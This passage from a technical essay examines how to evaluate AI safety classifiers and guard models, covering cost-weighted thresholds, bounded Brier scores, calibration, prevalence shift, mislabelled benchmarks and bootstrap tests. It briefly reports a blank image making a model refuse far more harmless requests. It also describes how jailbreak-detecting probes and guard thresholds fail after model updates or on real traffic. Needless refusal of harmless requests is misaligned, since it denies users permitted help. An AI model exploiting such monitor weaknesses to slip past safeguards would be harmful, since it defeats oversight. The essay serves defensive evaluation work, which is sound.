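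The formula gives the λ implied by an operator's decisions, which may not be the λ the operator believes in or the right one. Many operators keep a default threshold without knowing the slope or the prevalence. The blank-image effect is an extreme case because nobody chose it. One open model that Zhang and colleagues tested complied with only 2% of harmful requests without an image, so adding a blank image could reduce that compliance by at most 2 percentage points. Yet it raised refusals of harmless sensitive requests by 29 points. If 1% of sensitive requests were harmful, that trade would make sense only with a λ of at least about 1,400.

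Someone who refuses to weigh misses against false alarms can also reply that they are following a rule. A company might promise its users a false-alarm rate of no more than 1% and regard the implied λ as a by-product. If prevalence fell from 0.1% to 0.01% and the curve stayed the same, the implied λ would rise from 200 to 2,000 without any change in the company's values. This position is coherent, and the formula gives no grounds for rejecting it.

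But it can become wasteful when a company runs several classifiers. Suppose the implied λ is 200 for one and 20 for another, and a miss does equal harm in both. Raising the first threshold slightly would avoid 200 false alarms and add one miss. Lowering the second would add 200 false alarms and catch 10 more harmful messages. Doing both would catch nine more harmful messages with no extra false alarms. The company can find this improvement without knowing the right value of λ.

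The argument fails if the harms differ in severity, because a company should accept more false alarms to catch a dangerous biology request than to catch an insult. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) similarly argues that different thresholds for two groups of users make sense only if the operator considers misses worse in one group than in the other, which may be true if violating posts from the first group are more likely to lead to serious harm.

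### When a rough range is enough

A rough estimate of λ was enough to choose between P and R earlier, and a rough estimate of the cost of one kind of miss can also be enough. In the running example, let every error cost 1 except a biology miss, which costs k. P makes 12 biology misses and 82 other errors, so its total cost is 82 + 12k. The total is 196 + 4k for Q and 449 + k for R.

| Total cost | P | Q | R |
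|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 94 | 200 | 450 |
| k = 10 | 202 | 236 | 459 |
| k = 30 | 442 | 316 | 479 |
| k = 100 | 1,282 | 596 | 549 |
| k = 1,000 | 12,082 | 4,196 | 1,449 |

P has the lowest cost when k is below about 14, Q when k is between about 14 and 84, and R when k is above about 84. An operator who thinks a biology miss is between 20 and 70 times as bad as any other error can choose Q. One who thinks it is at least 1,000 times as bad can choose R without deciding whether the figure is 1,000 or 1 million, so the huge uncertainty about weapons queries doesn't affect this choice.

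If the range includes a crossing point, the operator can compare the worst outcomes. Suppose k could be anything from 50 to 150. Q could then cost up to 197 more than R, while R could cost at most 103 more than Q, so R is the safer choice.

These ranges depend on the other costs. If every cyber or self-harm miss costs 10 instead of 1, the totals for P, Q and R become 478 + 12k, 1,060 + 4k and 665 + k. P then has the lowest total when k is below 17, and R does when k is above 17. Q never has the lowest total once cyber and self-harm misses cost more than about 3.3 each. An operator should therefore vary all the uncertain costs together before trusting a range for one of them.

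A range of values for λ can also be enough to choose both the classifier and its threshold. Provost and Fawcett plot several ROC curves together and draw their convex hull, the tightest outward-bulging boundary around them. Only points on the hull can have the lowest expected cost, and each range of λ corresponds to a stretch of the hull. For example, the invented classifiers U and V have crossing curves. At a prevalence of 1%, U at a false-alarm rate of 1% has the lowest expected cost when λ is between about 1.2 and 59, and V at a false-alarm rate of 10% has the lowest when λ is between about 59 and 1,800. Most operators could say which of those ranges their own λ falls in.

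### The Brier score and its critics

If the ranking changes within the plausible range, an operator may want an average over that range. The ordinary Brier score instead averages over every possible weighting of misses against false alarms. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, showed that it can therefore favor a test that is less useful in practice.

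In one example, 20% of cancer patients have cancer that has spread to nearby lymph nodes. Missing the spread leads to a recurrence, while removing the nodes unnecessarily does comparatively little harm. One test catches 95% of the cases but wrongly flags half of the patients whose cancer hasn't spread. Another catches only 50% of the cases but wrongly flags 5%. Doctors should clearly prefer the first test, but the Brier score favours the second because the cancer hasn't spread in most patients.

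Net benefit ranks the tests sensibly. At a threshold of 5%, which treats a miss as 19 times as bad as an unnecessary operation, the first test has a net benefit of 0.169 and the second 0.098. Even operating on everyone, at 0.158, does better than the second test. Assel and colleagues admit that the range of thresholds is subjective, but argue that clinical decisions require such a judgement anyway. They acknowledge that they didn't test versions of the Brier score that allow for unequal costs.

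### Averaging over plausible prices

Flores and colleagues later proposed such a version, the bounded Brier score. As before, a false alarm costs c and a miss 1 − c, and the best threshold is c. The operator chooses the lowest and highest plausible values of c, called a and b. Any score below a is then raised to a, and any score above b is lowered to b, an operation called clipping. With y = 1 for a harmful message and y = 0 for a harmless one,

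bounded Brier = [mean of (y − clip(s))² − mean of (y − clip(y))²] / (b − a)

The second mean is what a perfect classifier would get after clipping, so subtracting it gives a perfect classifier a score of 0. The difference is twice the average cost when every c between a and b is equally likely.

Clipping works because differences outside the range don't affect any decision. If the threshold will be between 1% and 10%, the operator will flag both a message scored at 0.3 and one scored at 0.9. The table shows how much each message contributes to the two scores, with a = 0.01 and b = 0.1, so λ runs from 99 down to 9.

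| Message | Classifier's score | Ordinary Brier | Bounded Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.005 | 0.99 | 1.89 |
| Harmful | 0.04 | 0.92 | 1.24 |
| Harmful | 0.3 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Harmless | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Harmless | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.11 |

The ordinary score heavily penalizes the harmful message at 0.3, even though the operator would catch it. It also gives the two harmless messages very different penalties, although both are false alarms at every plausible threshold.

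On the two cancer tests, the bounded score agrees with net benefit. (Lower is better for both Brier scores.)

| Policy | Brier | Bounded Brier, 5% to 20% | Net benefit at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive test | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.169 |
| Specific test | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.098 |
| Operate on everyone | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.158 |

Flores and colleagues also reproduced the prediction models in the 2017 paper, but that part is less convincing. Their figures differ from the originals. The model they label well calibrated also has a worse Brier score than one that underestimates risk, which shouldn't happen if the labels are right.

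The bounded score addresses the complaint about implausible thresholds by requiring the operator to supply a range, as net benefit does. A smaller disagreement remains about whether to average over the range or look at each threshold. The choice makes no difference for the two cancer tests. Their costs are equal when λ is 4, and the sensitive test has the lower cost at any higher value, so a doctor needs to know only that a miss is more than 4 times as bad as a false alarm. Averaging is useful when the ranking changes within the range, but a single average hides that change. Assel and Vickers (2025), in *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently*, have since extended their criticism to the F score and still recommend net benefit.

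### A reversal in breast-cancer prediction

Flores and colleagues applied the bounded score to models that predict breast cancer. Guidelines often recommend the preventive drug tamoxifen to women whose risk is above a threshold, but the threshold varies. The historical standard is 1.66%, and the US Preventive Services Task Force now recommends 3%. These thresholds imply that a missed cancer is between 32 and 59 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

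The comparison included two logistic regression models and two XGBoost models, which combine many decision trees. One XGBoost model used an internal threshold of 2% during training.

| Model | AUROC | Brier | Bounded Brier, 1.66% to 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.601 | 0.0263 | 0.000662 |
| Logistic regression with breast density | 0.606 | 0.0263 | 0.000662 |
| XGBoost | 0.574 | 0.0263 | 0.000662 |
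| XGBoost, 2% threshold | 0.591 | 0.0415 | 0.000545 |

The last model has by far the worst Brier score but the best bounded score. Small changes to the range don't affect its lead. (The published bounded scores apparently leave out the division by b − a, which doesn't change the ranking.)

The other three models may be weak baselines, though. Their Brier score implies that about 2.7% of the women in the test data had cancer. Predicting a 2.7% risk for every woman would give a log loss of about 0.124, better than these models' 0.155 or 0.156, so their probabilities are probably badly calibrated. Treating every woman would also beat them on the bounded score, at about 0.00061. Recalibrating the three models might remove much of the gap. The case is good evidence that the range can reverse a ranking, but weaker evidence that the tuned model is better at predicting cancer.

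The bounded score also assumes that prevalence is the same in testing and use, that each decision is independent, and that the operator treats the scores as probabilities and always uses the threshold that matches the costs. It further assumes that the direct cost of a flag is the same whether or not the flag is right, and that the harm of a miss stays fixed while the cost of flagging varies. The assumption about flags fits human review, where every flag takes a reviewer's time, but it fits blocking less well, because blocking an attacker has almost no direct cost.

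Another problem is that the bounded Brier score gives little weight to the high end of a wide range. If λ could be anything from 10 to 1,000, only about 10% of the weight falls on values above 100. Flores and colleagues also give a bounded version of log loss, which doesn't have this problem.

### Attempts to measure the costs

The cost of human review is fairly easy to measure, because a company knows what it pays its reviewers. *TAR on Social Media* (2021) accounts for this cost in content moderation with a method adapted from civil litigation, where lawyers pay people to review huge numbers of documents. The harm done by misses and false alarms is much harder to express in money.

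Lammerts, Lippmann and colleagues (*How do you feel?*, 2023) tried to measure the costs of misses and false alarms by asking users. They recruited 160 people, including 24 for a pilot, and showed them tweets along with the decisions of a fictional social network. Participants rated how strongly they agreed or disagreed with each decision. Half used a 100-point scale, and half could give any number they chose, which Lammerts and colleagues then rescaled.

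| Average rating | Open-ended scale | 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful tweet caught | 18.15 | 77.00 |
| Harmless tweet left alone | 36.32 | 86.31 |
| False alarm | −16.69 | −51.00 |
| Miss | −28.08 | −62.43 |
| Decision sent to a person | −4.82 | −16.37 |

If we count only the errors, a miss is about 1.7 times as bad as a false alarm on the open-ended scale and 1.2 times as bad on the other. The paper's table contradicts its text, which concludes that users would rather see hate speech than have an innocent person punished.

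The value of λ also depends on how one treats correct decisions. A miss does harm and also loses the value of a hit, while a false alarm also loses the value of a correct pass. Including those values gives a λ of (18.15 + 28.08) / (36.32 + 16.69), or about 0.87, on the open-ended scale and 1.02 on the other. The same survey therefore supports values from 0.87 to 1.7, a narrow range which suggests that ordinary users consider the two errors about equally bad for hate speech. But only 68 people used each scale in the main study, and users' feelings about tweets are no guide to weapons queries, whose effects users cannot judge.

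These assigned values changed which of three hate-speech classifiers looked best. When correct decisions were assigned no value, a convolutional neural network produced the most value on new data, although a DistilBERT model was more accurate (64.3% versus 62.4%). But at the settings that maximized value, the system sent at least 98% of the decisions to people, so this result is weak evidence of how good the classifiers were.

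An average rating of how bad an error is can also hide disagreement. In *Remove, Reduce, Inform* (2022), raters researched news articles before saying what platforms should do about them, and for many articles they reached no consensus. *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media* (2023) cites a representative survey of 983 US adults in which 52.4% preferred a personal setting for hate speech to a platform-wide default. Personal settings are a good solution when an error mainly affects the user who chose the setting, but they would make no sense for weapons queries, where a miss endangers other people.

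*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates how serious a false alarm is from how much the refused answer could improve a system's security and how often legitimate users ask for it. The estimate is not in dollars, but it is enough to identify the worst false alarms, such as refusals to answer common questions when the answers would help defenders a lot.

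Estimates for catastrophic misuse usually concern a whole product. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a case in which releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the model is initially as likely to be safe as unsafe. A regulator would then need at least 915 tests without a failure to rule out a harm rate of 1 in 100, and at least 92,097 to rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000. The ratio of 100 is an assumption, and even when it is fixed, the number of tests required varies about a hundredfold depending on which harm rate must be ruled out.

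Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, go further and model how safeguards reduce expected harm. Experts estimate the number of serious attempts per year, the damage from a success, and the chance of success for an attacker who invests a given amount of time. The yearly risk is

attempts × damage × average chance of success

Testers then measure how long it takes to get around the safeguards, and the model adds that time to the time an attacker would need without them. Some attackers give up, which lowers the average chance of success. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes the aim as finding which safeguard measurements match a given level of risk.

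Suppose there are 10 attempts a year, a success does $100 billion of damage, and the chatbot raises the average chance of success from 0.10% to 0.13%. The added risk is $300 million a year. If the number of attempts, the damage, and the increase in the chance of success could each be ten times too low, the true figure could be 1,000 times higher. Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but they consider an uncertain model generally better than none.

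Their model also suggests that the harm from a miss varies. An attacker needs many answers over weeks or months, and each miss does harm only by saving the attacker time. Fifty misses that all help one determined attacker could be far worse than fifty spread among people who soon give up, but expected cost with a single λ would count them the same.

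## Whether the test data resemble deployment

A company can know what each flag triggers and how serious each error is, and still choose the wrong classifier because its test messages differ from the ones its users send. The test set may contain a far higher proportion of harmful messages than real traffic, or its labels may follow a different policy. It may also have so few examples of a rare harm that the classifiers' ranking depends on chance.

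### The same error rates at two prevalences

About half of the items in Hu's Safety-Flag benchmark are harmful. Gemma-2-9B missed 7.5% of the harmful items and wrongly flagged 27.2% of the harmless ones. Qwen2.5-7B missed 26.1% and wrongly flagged 15.1%. If those rates stayed the same on other traffic, 1,000 messages would produce these results:

| | Hits | Misses | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
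| Gemma, 50% harmful | 462 | 38 | 136 | 0.84 |
| Qwen, 50% harmful | 370 | 130 | 76 | 0.78 |
| Gemma, 5% harmful | 46 | 4 | 258 | 0.26 |
| Qwen, 5% harmful | 37 | 13 | 143 | 0.32 |

The F1 here is for the harmful class alone. In terms of prevalence,

F1 = 2π × recall / (π + π × recall + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate)

When 5% of messages are harmful, Gemma's F1 is 2 × 0.05 × 0.925 / (0.05 + 0.046 + 0.258), or about 0.26. Gemma has the higher F1 when more than about 25% of messages are harmful, and Qwen has the higher F1 below that, because Gemma's higher false-alarm rate matters more when harmless messages are more common.

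At 5%, Gemma makes 115 more false alarms per 1,000 messages than Qwen but about 9 fewer misses, so Gemma is the better choice if a miss is more than about 12 times as bad as a false alarm.

The calculation assumes that harmful and harmless messages are each as hard to recognize in real traffic as in the test. Under that assumption, precision, F1, AUPRC and expected cost change with prevalence, while recall, the false-alarm rate and AUROC don't. For example, a classifier with 95% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate has a precision of 99% when half of the messages are harmful. When 0.1% are harmful, a million messages contain 1,000 harmful ones. The classifier catches 950 of them and raises 9,990 false alarms, so its precision is about 9%.

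Test results for Polish guard models reversed between a benchmark and real prompts. *Baszta* (Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski, 2026) compared several guards on PolyGuardPrompts, a benchmark unrelated to POLY-GUARD, in which about 44% of the prompts are harmful. *Bielik Guard* (2026), which introduces one of the guards, had tested three of them on 3,000 random prompts from Polish users.

| | F1, benchmark | False-alarm rate, benchmark | Precision, user prompts | False-alarm rate, user prompts |
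|---|---|---|---|---|
| HerBERT-PL-Guard | 0.816 | 7.0% | 31.6% | 4.7% |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6B) | 0.766 | 8.5% | 11.4% | 17.2% |
| Bielik Guard (0.1B) | 0.475 | 19.7% | 77.7% | 0.6% |

Bielik Guard has the worst F1 on the benchmark but by far the best precision on user prompts. Górski and colleagues attribute the reversal to prevalence, which was only a few percent among the user prompts. Prevalence can't be the whole explanation, because Bielik Guard's false-alarm rate also went from the highest of the three classifiers on the benchmark to the lowest on user prompts, and a false-alarm rate doesn't depend on prevalence.

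Some of that change may come from how the two tests judged the guards. Annotators judged each guard's flags on user prompts against that guard's own policy, while the benchmark applied one set of labels to every guard. Bielik Guard's developers also ran the user test themselves, and it didn't measure recall. The user test is still good evidence that a benchmark's false-alarm rate can be badly wrong for real traffic.

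### The case for balanced test sets

Testers still have good reasons to make about half of a test set harmful. Hu did so because a model that flags everything would score well on a test with only harmful items.

Balance also makes errors easier to interpret. Kang and colleagues found that the guards they tested usually had higher precision than recall, and concluded that the guards tend to let harmful content through to avoid false alarms. This follows because precision exceeds recall exactly when there are fewer false alarms than misses, and with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, that means the false-alarm rate is lower than the miss rate. If only 5% of the items were harmful, comparing precision with recall would reveal much less, because even a classifier with equal miss and false-alarm rates would make far more false alarms than misses.

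The strongest reason to use a balanced test set is that it requires less labelling. If 0.1% of messages are harmful, a tester would have to label about 100,000 random messages to find 100 harmful ones, whereas a balanced set needs only 200 messages to include that many.

But precision and F1 measured on a balanced set describe a service where half of the messages are harmful, and hardly any service is like that. Testers can avoid this problem by using the set to measure only the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, then calculating the other metrics from those rates and the prevalence they expect. They can also measure the false-alarm rate on a random sample of real traffic. This takes little labelling when harm is rare, because the number of harmless messages is then close to the total, and people need to read only the flagged messages to count the false alarms. For example, Bielik Guard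 flagged about 85 of the 3,000 Polish prompts.

A test set with almost no harmless items is much worse than a balanced one. Gadzi Język, a set of 520 adversarial Polish prompts, has no harmless prompts, and 505 of its prompts carry the label "crime". Górski and colleagues calculated that a classifier that gave every prompt only the label "crime" would have a micro-F1 of 0.910 on their test portion, compared with 0.903 for Bielik Guard with thresholds tuned for this dataset.

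### Scores that mean something different on new data

The cheapest threshold, 1 / (1 + λ), works only if the scores are calibrated. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models for this on public datasets of prompts and responses. They grouped each model's verdicts into bins by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error (ECE):

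ECE = Σ (share of verdicts in the bin × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|)

An expected calibration error (ECE) of 10% means that confidence and accuracy differ by 10 percentage points on average. WildGuard had the lowest average ECE on user prompts, at 14.4%, but its ECE ranged from 4.4% to 33.8% across datasets, so a threshold that suits one dataset may be very unsuitable for another. The main problem was overconfidence. Several models were over 90% confident in most of their verdicts, even on data where they were often wrong.

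A high F1 doesn't rule out poor calibration. On prompts written to get around safeguards, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9%. Overconfidence can account for at most about 13 points of that ECE, because an F1 of 92.8% means that at most about 13% of the verdicts were wrong. If the published figures are right, WildGuard was mostly correct on these prompts but much less confident than it should have been. An operator who raised its threshold to reduce false alarms could then lose many correct flags.

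Górski and colleagues saw harm scores fall in this way in an early version of their own classifier, Baszta. Self-harm messages had an average self-harm score of 0.81 on familiar data but only 0.27 on Gadzi Język. The classifier still ranked Gadzi Język's self-harm prompts above the others very well, with an AUROC of 0.94, but at a threshold of 0.5 it would probably have missed most of the self-harm prompts.

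Newer guards still have this problem:

- Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UNIGUARD*, tested guards on unfamiliar kinds of input, such as logs of AI agents' actions and custom written policies. Every public guard had an ECE above 30% on at least one of them.
- *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) introduces a guard with an average ECE of 8.75%, the lowest in its comparison. Qwen3Guard had a high AUPRC in the same tests but made many more errors with a confidence above 90%.
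- *CorrectGuard* (2026) trains separate models to estimate whether a guard's verdict is right. On unseen datasets their AUROC stayed high, but the best ECE was 20.6%.

Part of the miscalibration is easy to fix if only the prevalence has changed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the example of a safety classifier trained on posts of which 20% were unsafe and then used where 35% are. The correction multiplies the odds implied by each score by a constant:

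new odds = old odds × [new π / (1 − new π)] / [old π / (1 − old π)]

In this example the constant is about 2.15, so a score of 0.50 becomes 0.68. The change is much bigger when a classifier calibrated on data that are 50% harmful runs on chatbot traffic that is 1% harmful. A score of 0.90 then becomes 0.08. An operator who considers a miss 10 times as bad as a false alarm has a threshold of about 0.09, and should let that message through.

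The correction fails if the messages themselves have changed, for instance because attackers have found new phrasings. The operator then needs labelled examples from the new traffic. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* cites a finding that as few as 50 can restore most of the lost calibration. For rare harms, though, the operator would have to search for harmful examples, because at a prevalence of 1%, a random sample of 50 messages has a 61% chance of containing none.

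### Thresholds that stop working

Even without calibrated scores, an operator can set a threshold by capping the false-alarm rate, but the harmless test messages must resemble real ones. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested this with detectors that read a chatbot's internal activations to spot attempts to get around its safeguards. They set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions, then applied it to harmless prompts from real users.

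One detector, run on four chat models, wrongly flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the real prompts. Because the thresholds were set with only 200 prompts, chance alone could raise this rate to about 9%, but most of the detectors tested exceeded that. In a second collection of real prompts, 19 of 20 combinations of detector and chat model wrongly flagged more than 5% of them.

When Tehabsim and colleagues set the thresholds with real prompts instead, false-alarm rates were close to 5%, but recall could be very low even where AUROC was high. On one type of attack, a detector with an AUROC of 0.94 caught only 11% of the attempts, and most attempts scored just below the threshold.

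A threshold can also fail when the company updates its chatbot, even if the users stay the same. Probes are at risk because an update changes the activations they read. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained probes on one version of a language model and set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then updated the model without changing the probes or threshold.

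Out of 18 comparisons, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 and fell by more than half in one. The two most striking cases were these:

| Update | False-alarm rate | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat version | 1.01% → 15.12% | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Mistral-7B chat version, v0.1 to v0.2 | fell by about 95% | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

After the first update, false alarms at a service with a million harmless messages a day would have risen from about 10,000 a day to about 150,000. After the second, the probe missed nearly two thirds of the harmful prompts instead of about a quarter.

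AUROC revealed neither failure. It changed by at most 0.0058 in the 18 comparisons, and a published test for outdated probes that relies on AUROC flagged none of them. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same when every score rises by the same amount. Such a shift can still raise the false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold. If the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve, adding 1.3 standard deviations to each one raises the rate from 1% to 15%.

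The size of the problem varied with the type of update and the cap. The rate at least doubled in eight of the nine comparisons in one group, where most updates turned a base model into a chat model. It did so in only two of the other nine, which covered updates to chat models and individual training steps. Shire and Kim warn that the two groups also differed in prompt format, so the type of update may not be the cause. When they set the threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts instead of 1%, the rate at least doubled in only five of the 18 comparisons. A strict cap seems more fragile, although the five comparisons that fell below a doubling at 5% had shown only two- to threefold increases at 1%.

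A comparison of two probes under a 1% cap is valid only for the version of the chatbot that the tester used.

### Labels and policies that differ from the operator's

A classifier's error is a disagreement with a label, and sometimes the label follows a different policy from the classifier's. ShieldGemma, whose policy covers four types of harm, missed 50.2% of the harmful items in Hu's tests. Those tests covered many more types of harm, and ShieldGemma missed most of the harmful items in BeaverTails, which has 14 categories. The 50.2% is a reason for concern if a company wants broad protection, but it could greatly overstate the misses for a company that needs only those four types.

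The definition of "harmless" matters just as much. Górski and colleagues ran Baszta with the same thresholds on several datasets, and it flagged 5.5% of genuinely safe text but 85.5% of the harmless class in BAN-PL, a collection of posts from a Polish social network. In BAN-PL, "harmless" means that moderators left the post up, and many of those posts are full of profanity and insults. Bielik Guard had a higher F1 than Baszta on BAN-PL (0.754 against 0.667) but a lower one on a cyberbullying dataset (0.438 against 0.671). Which classifier is better depends on whether the operator wants to detect foul language or predict what a moderator would remove.

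Some labels are wrong under any sensible policy. *The Problem with Safety Classification is not just the Models* (Vajjala, 2025) examined four multilingual datasets and found innocent prompts labelled harmful, such as "Who are the people getting married?" *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) checked 1,420 apparent errors on English benchmarks and found that 77% of the apparent misses were harmless messages wrongly labelled harmful, whereas only 3% of the apparent false alarms had a wrong label. The developers were checking their own evaluation results, so they had an incentive to blame the labels, but bias alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

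Wrong labels can reverse the ranking of two classifiers. Suppose a test set has 100 messages labelled harmful, of which 15 are actually harmless. The first classifier catches 80 of the 85 harmful messages and passes all 15 harmless ones. The second catches 75 of the harmful messages and flags 10 of the harmless ones. Measured recall is 80% for the first and 85% for the second, because the second classifier's 10 false positives are counted as correct. True recall is 94% for the first and 88% for the second.

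The wording of a policy can also change verdicts. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) studied language models that read a written policy and judge whether an AI agent acted safely. They reworded the policy, had three annotators confirm that its meaning was unchanged, and counted how many verdicts flipped. The models sometimes give different verdicts on an identical prompt, so the researchers subtracted the rate at which this happened, which was between 0.7% and 6.8%.

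Moving the exceptions to the start of the policy flipped 9.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts beyond that baseline. Rewrites of this kind caused no extra flips in GPT-5.6-sol, the largest model tested, so this weakness may be fading. But the ranking of the four smaller models depended on the policy. GPT-5.4-mini was the most stable of them under one policy and the least stable under another.

Real differences in policy had a much larger effect. Switching from a strict policy to a lenient one that covered the same risks changed 32% to 71% of the verdicts, almost all from unsafe to safe. These changes are correct, but they mean that a benchmark with strict labels can be a poor guide to how a classifier will perform for a company with a lenient policy. For classifiers that take a policy as input, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, a tester should use the company's own policy and label the test messages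 under it. Testing a few rewordings of the policy would show whether the gap between two classifiers is larger than the effect of the wording.

### When a reversal is only noise

In the invented test set of 10,000 messages, Q caught 16 of the 20 harmful biology messages, a recall of 0.80. The 95% Wilson interval for that recall is wide, from about 0.58 to 0.92, because the recall depends on only those 20 messages.

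Macro-F1 gives those 20 messages a third of the weight. Q scored 0.80 and P scored 0.74. P would have led by 0.785 to 0.779 if it had caught 11 biology messages instead of 8 and Q had caught 14 instead of 16, a change of five messages out of 10,000.

Expected cost has the same weakness when rare misses are weighted heavily. With a weight of 50 for each biology miss and 1 for every other error, Q cost 396 and R cost 499. If Q had missed three more biology cases, its cost would have been 546, higher than R's.

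A paired bootstrap can show whether a difference is larger than chance would produce. The tester draws a new test set of the same size at random from the original messages, so some messages appear more than once and others not at all. Each message keeps both classifiers' verdicts. The tester calculates the difference between the two scores on the new set and repeats the process a few thousand times. If the interval containing the middle 95% of the differences includes zero, the ranking is uncertain. Pairing helps because a message that is hard for one classifier is often hard for the other. If the tester resampled each classifier's results separately, one classifier's sample could contain more hard messages by chance, which would look like a difference between the classifiers.

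Górski and colleagues used this method to test an apparent win over Bielik Guard on Gadzi Język. Their classifier had a macro-F1 of 0.699 and Bielik Guard had 0.619, but they had tuned only their own thresholds. With both tuned on the same data, the results were:

| | Baszta | Bielik Guard | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micro-F1 | 0.929 | 0.903 | +0.026 | +0.004 to +0.049 |
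| Macro-F1 | 0.712 | 0.782 | −0.070 | −0.263 to +0.046 |

Micro-F1 and macro-F1 rank the classifiers in opposite orders, but only the micro-F1 difference has an interval that excludes zero. The macro-F1 interval is wide because one of the five labels, vulgarity, has only four positive examples in the whole dataset, so the apparent reversal may be due to chance. A bootstrap can show that the micro-F1 lead is real on this kind of data but not that it matters, and the lead means little because labelling everything "crime" would score 0.910.

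The bootstrap is also unreliable when there are very few positives. If a classifier catches all 20 of 20 harmful messages, every resample gives a recall of 100%, so the interval has no width. Wilson's formula gives a more realistic range of 84% to 100%.

The number of harmful messages a comparison needs depends on two quantities. Let d be the true gap in recall between the classifiers, and q the share of harmful messages that exactly one of them catches. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level, the test needs roughly

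n = 7.85 × q / d²

Suppose the classifiers disagree on 20% of the harmful messages. The last column shows how many random messages a tester would have to collect if only 0.2% were harmful, as with biology in the example.

| Gap in recall | Harmful messages needed | Random messages needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 40 | 20,000 |
| 10 points | 160 | 80,000 |
| 5 points | 630 | 315,000 |
| 2 points | 3,900 | 2 million |

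The 20 biology messages are just enough to distinguish P from Q, whose recalls differ by 40 points, if Q catches everything P does. Distinguishing Q from R, whose recalls differ by 15 points, would take at least 52 messages.

Small samples can still be enough to rank models whose performance differs widely. When Hu cut Safety-Flag from about 200 items per dataset to about 100, the macro-F1 ranking hardly changed. But the scores ranged from 0.44 to 0.82, and each pooled hundreds of harmful items. Ranking two similar guards on 20 examples from a rare domain is much harder.

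Per-domain tables also make it more likely that some difference will appear significant by chance. If a tester compares two equally good classifiers in 13 independent domains at the 5% level, there is a 49% chance that at least one domain shows a significant difference. The tester can require stronger evidence in each domain, for example by dividing the 5% by 13, but then needs even more harmful messages to detect a real difference.
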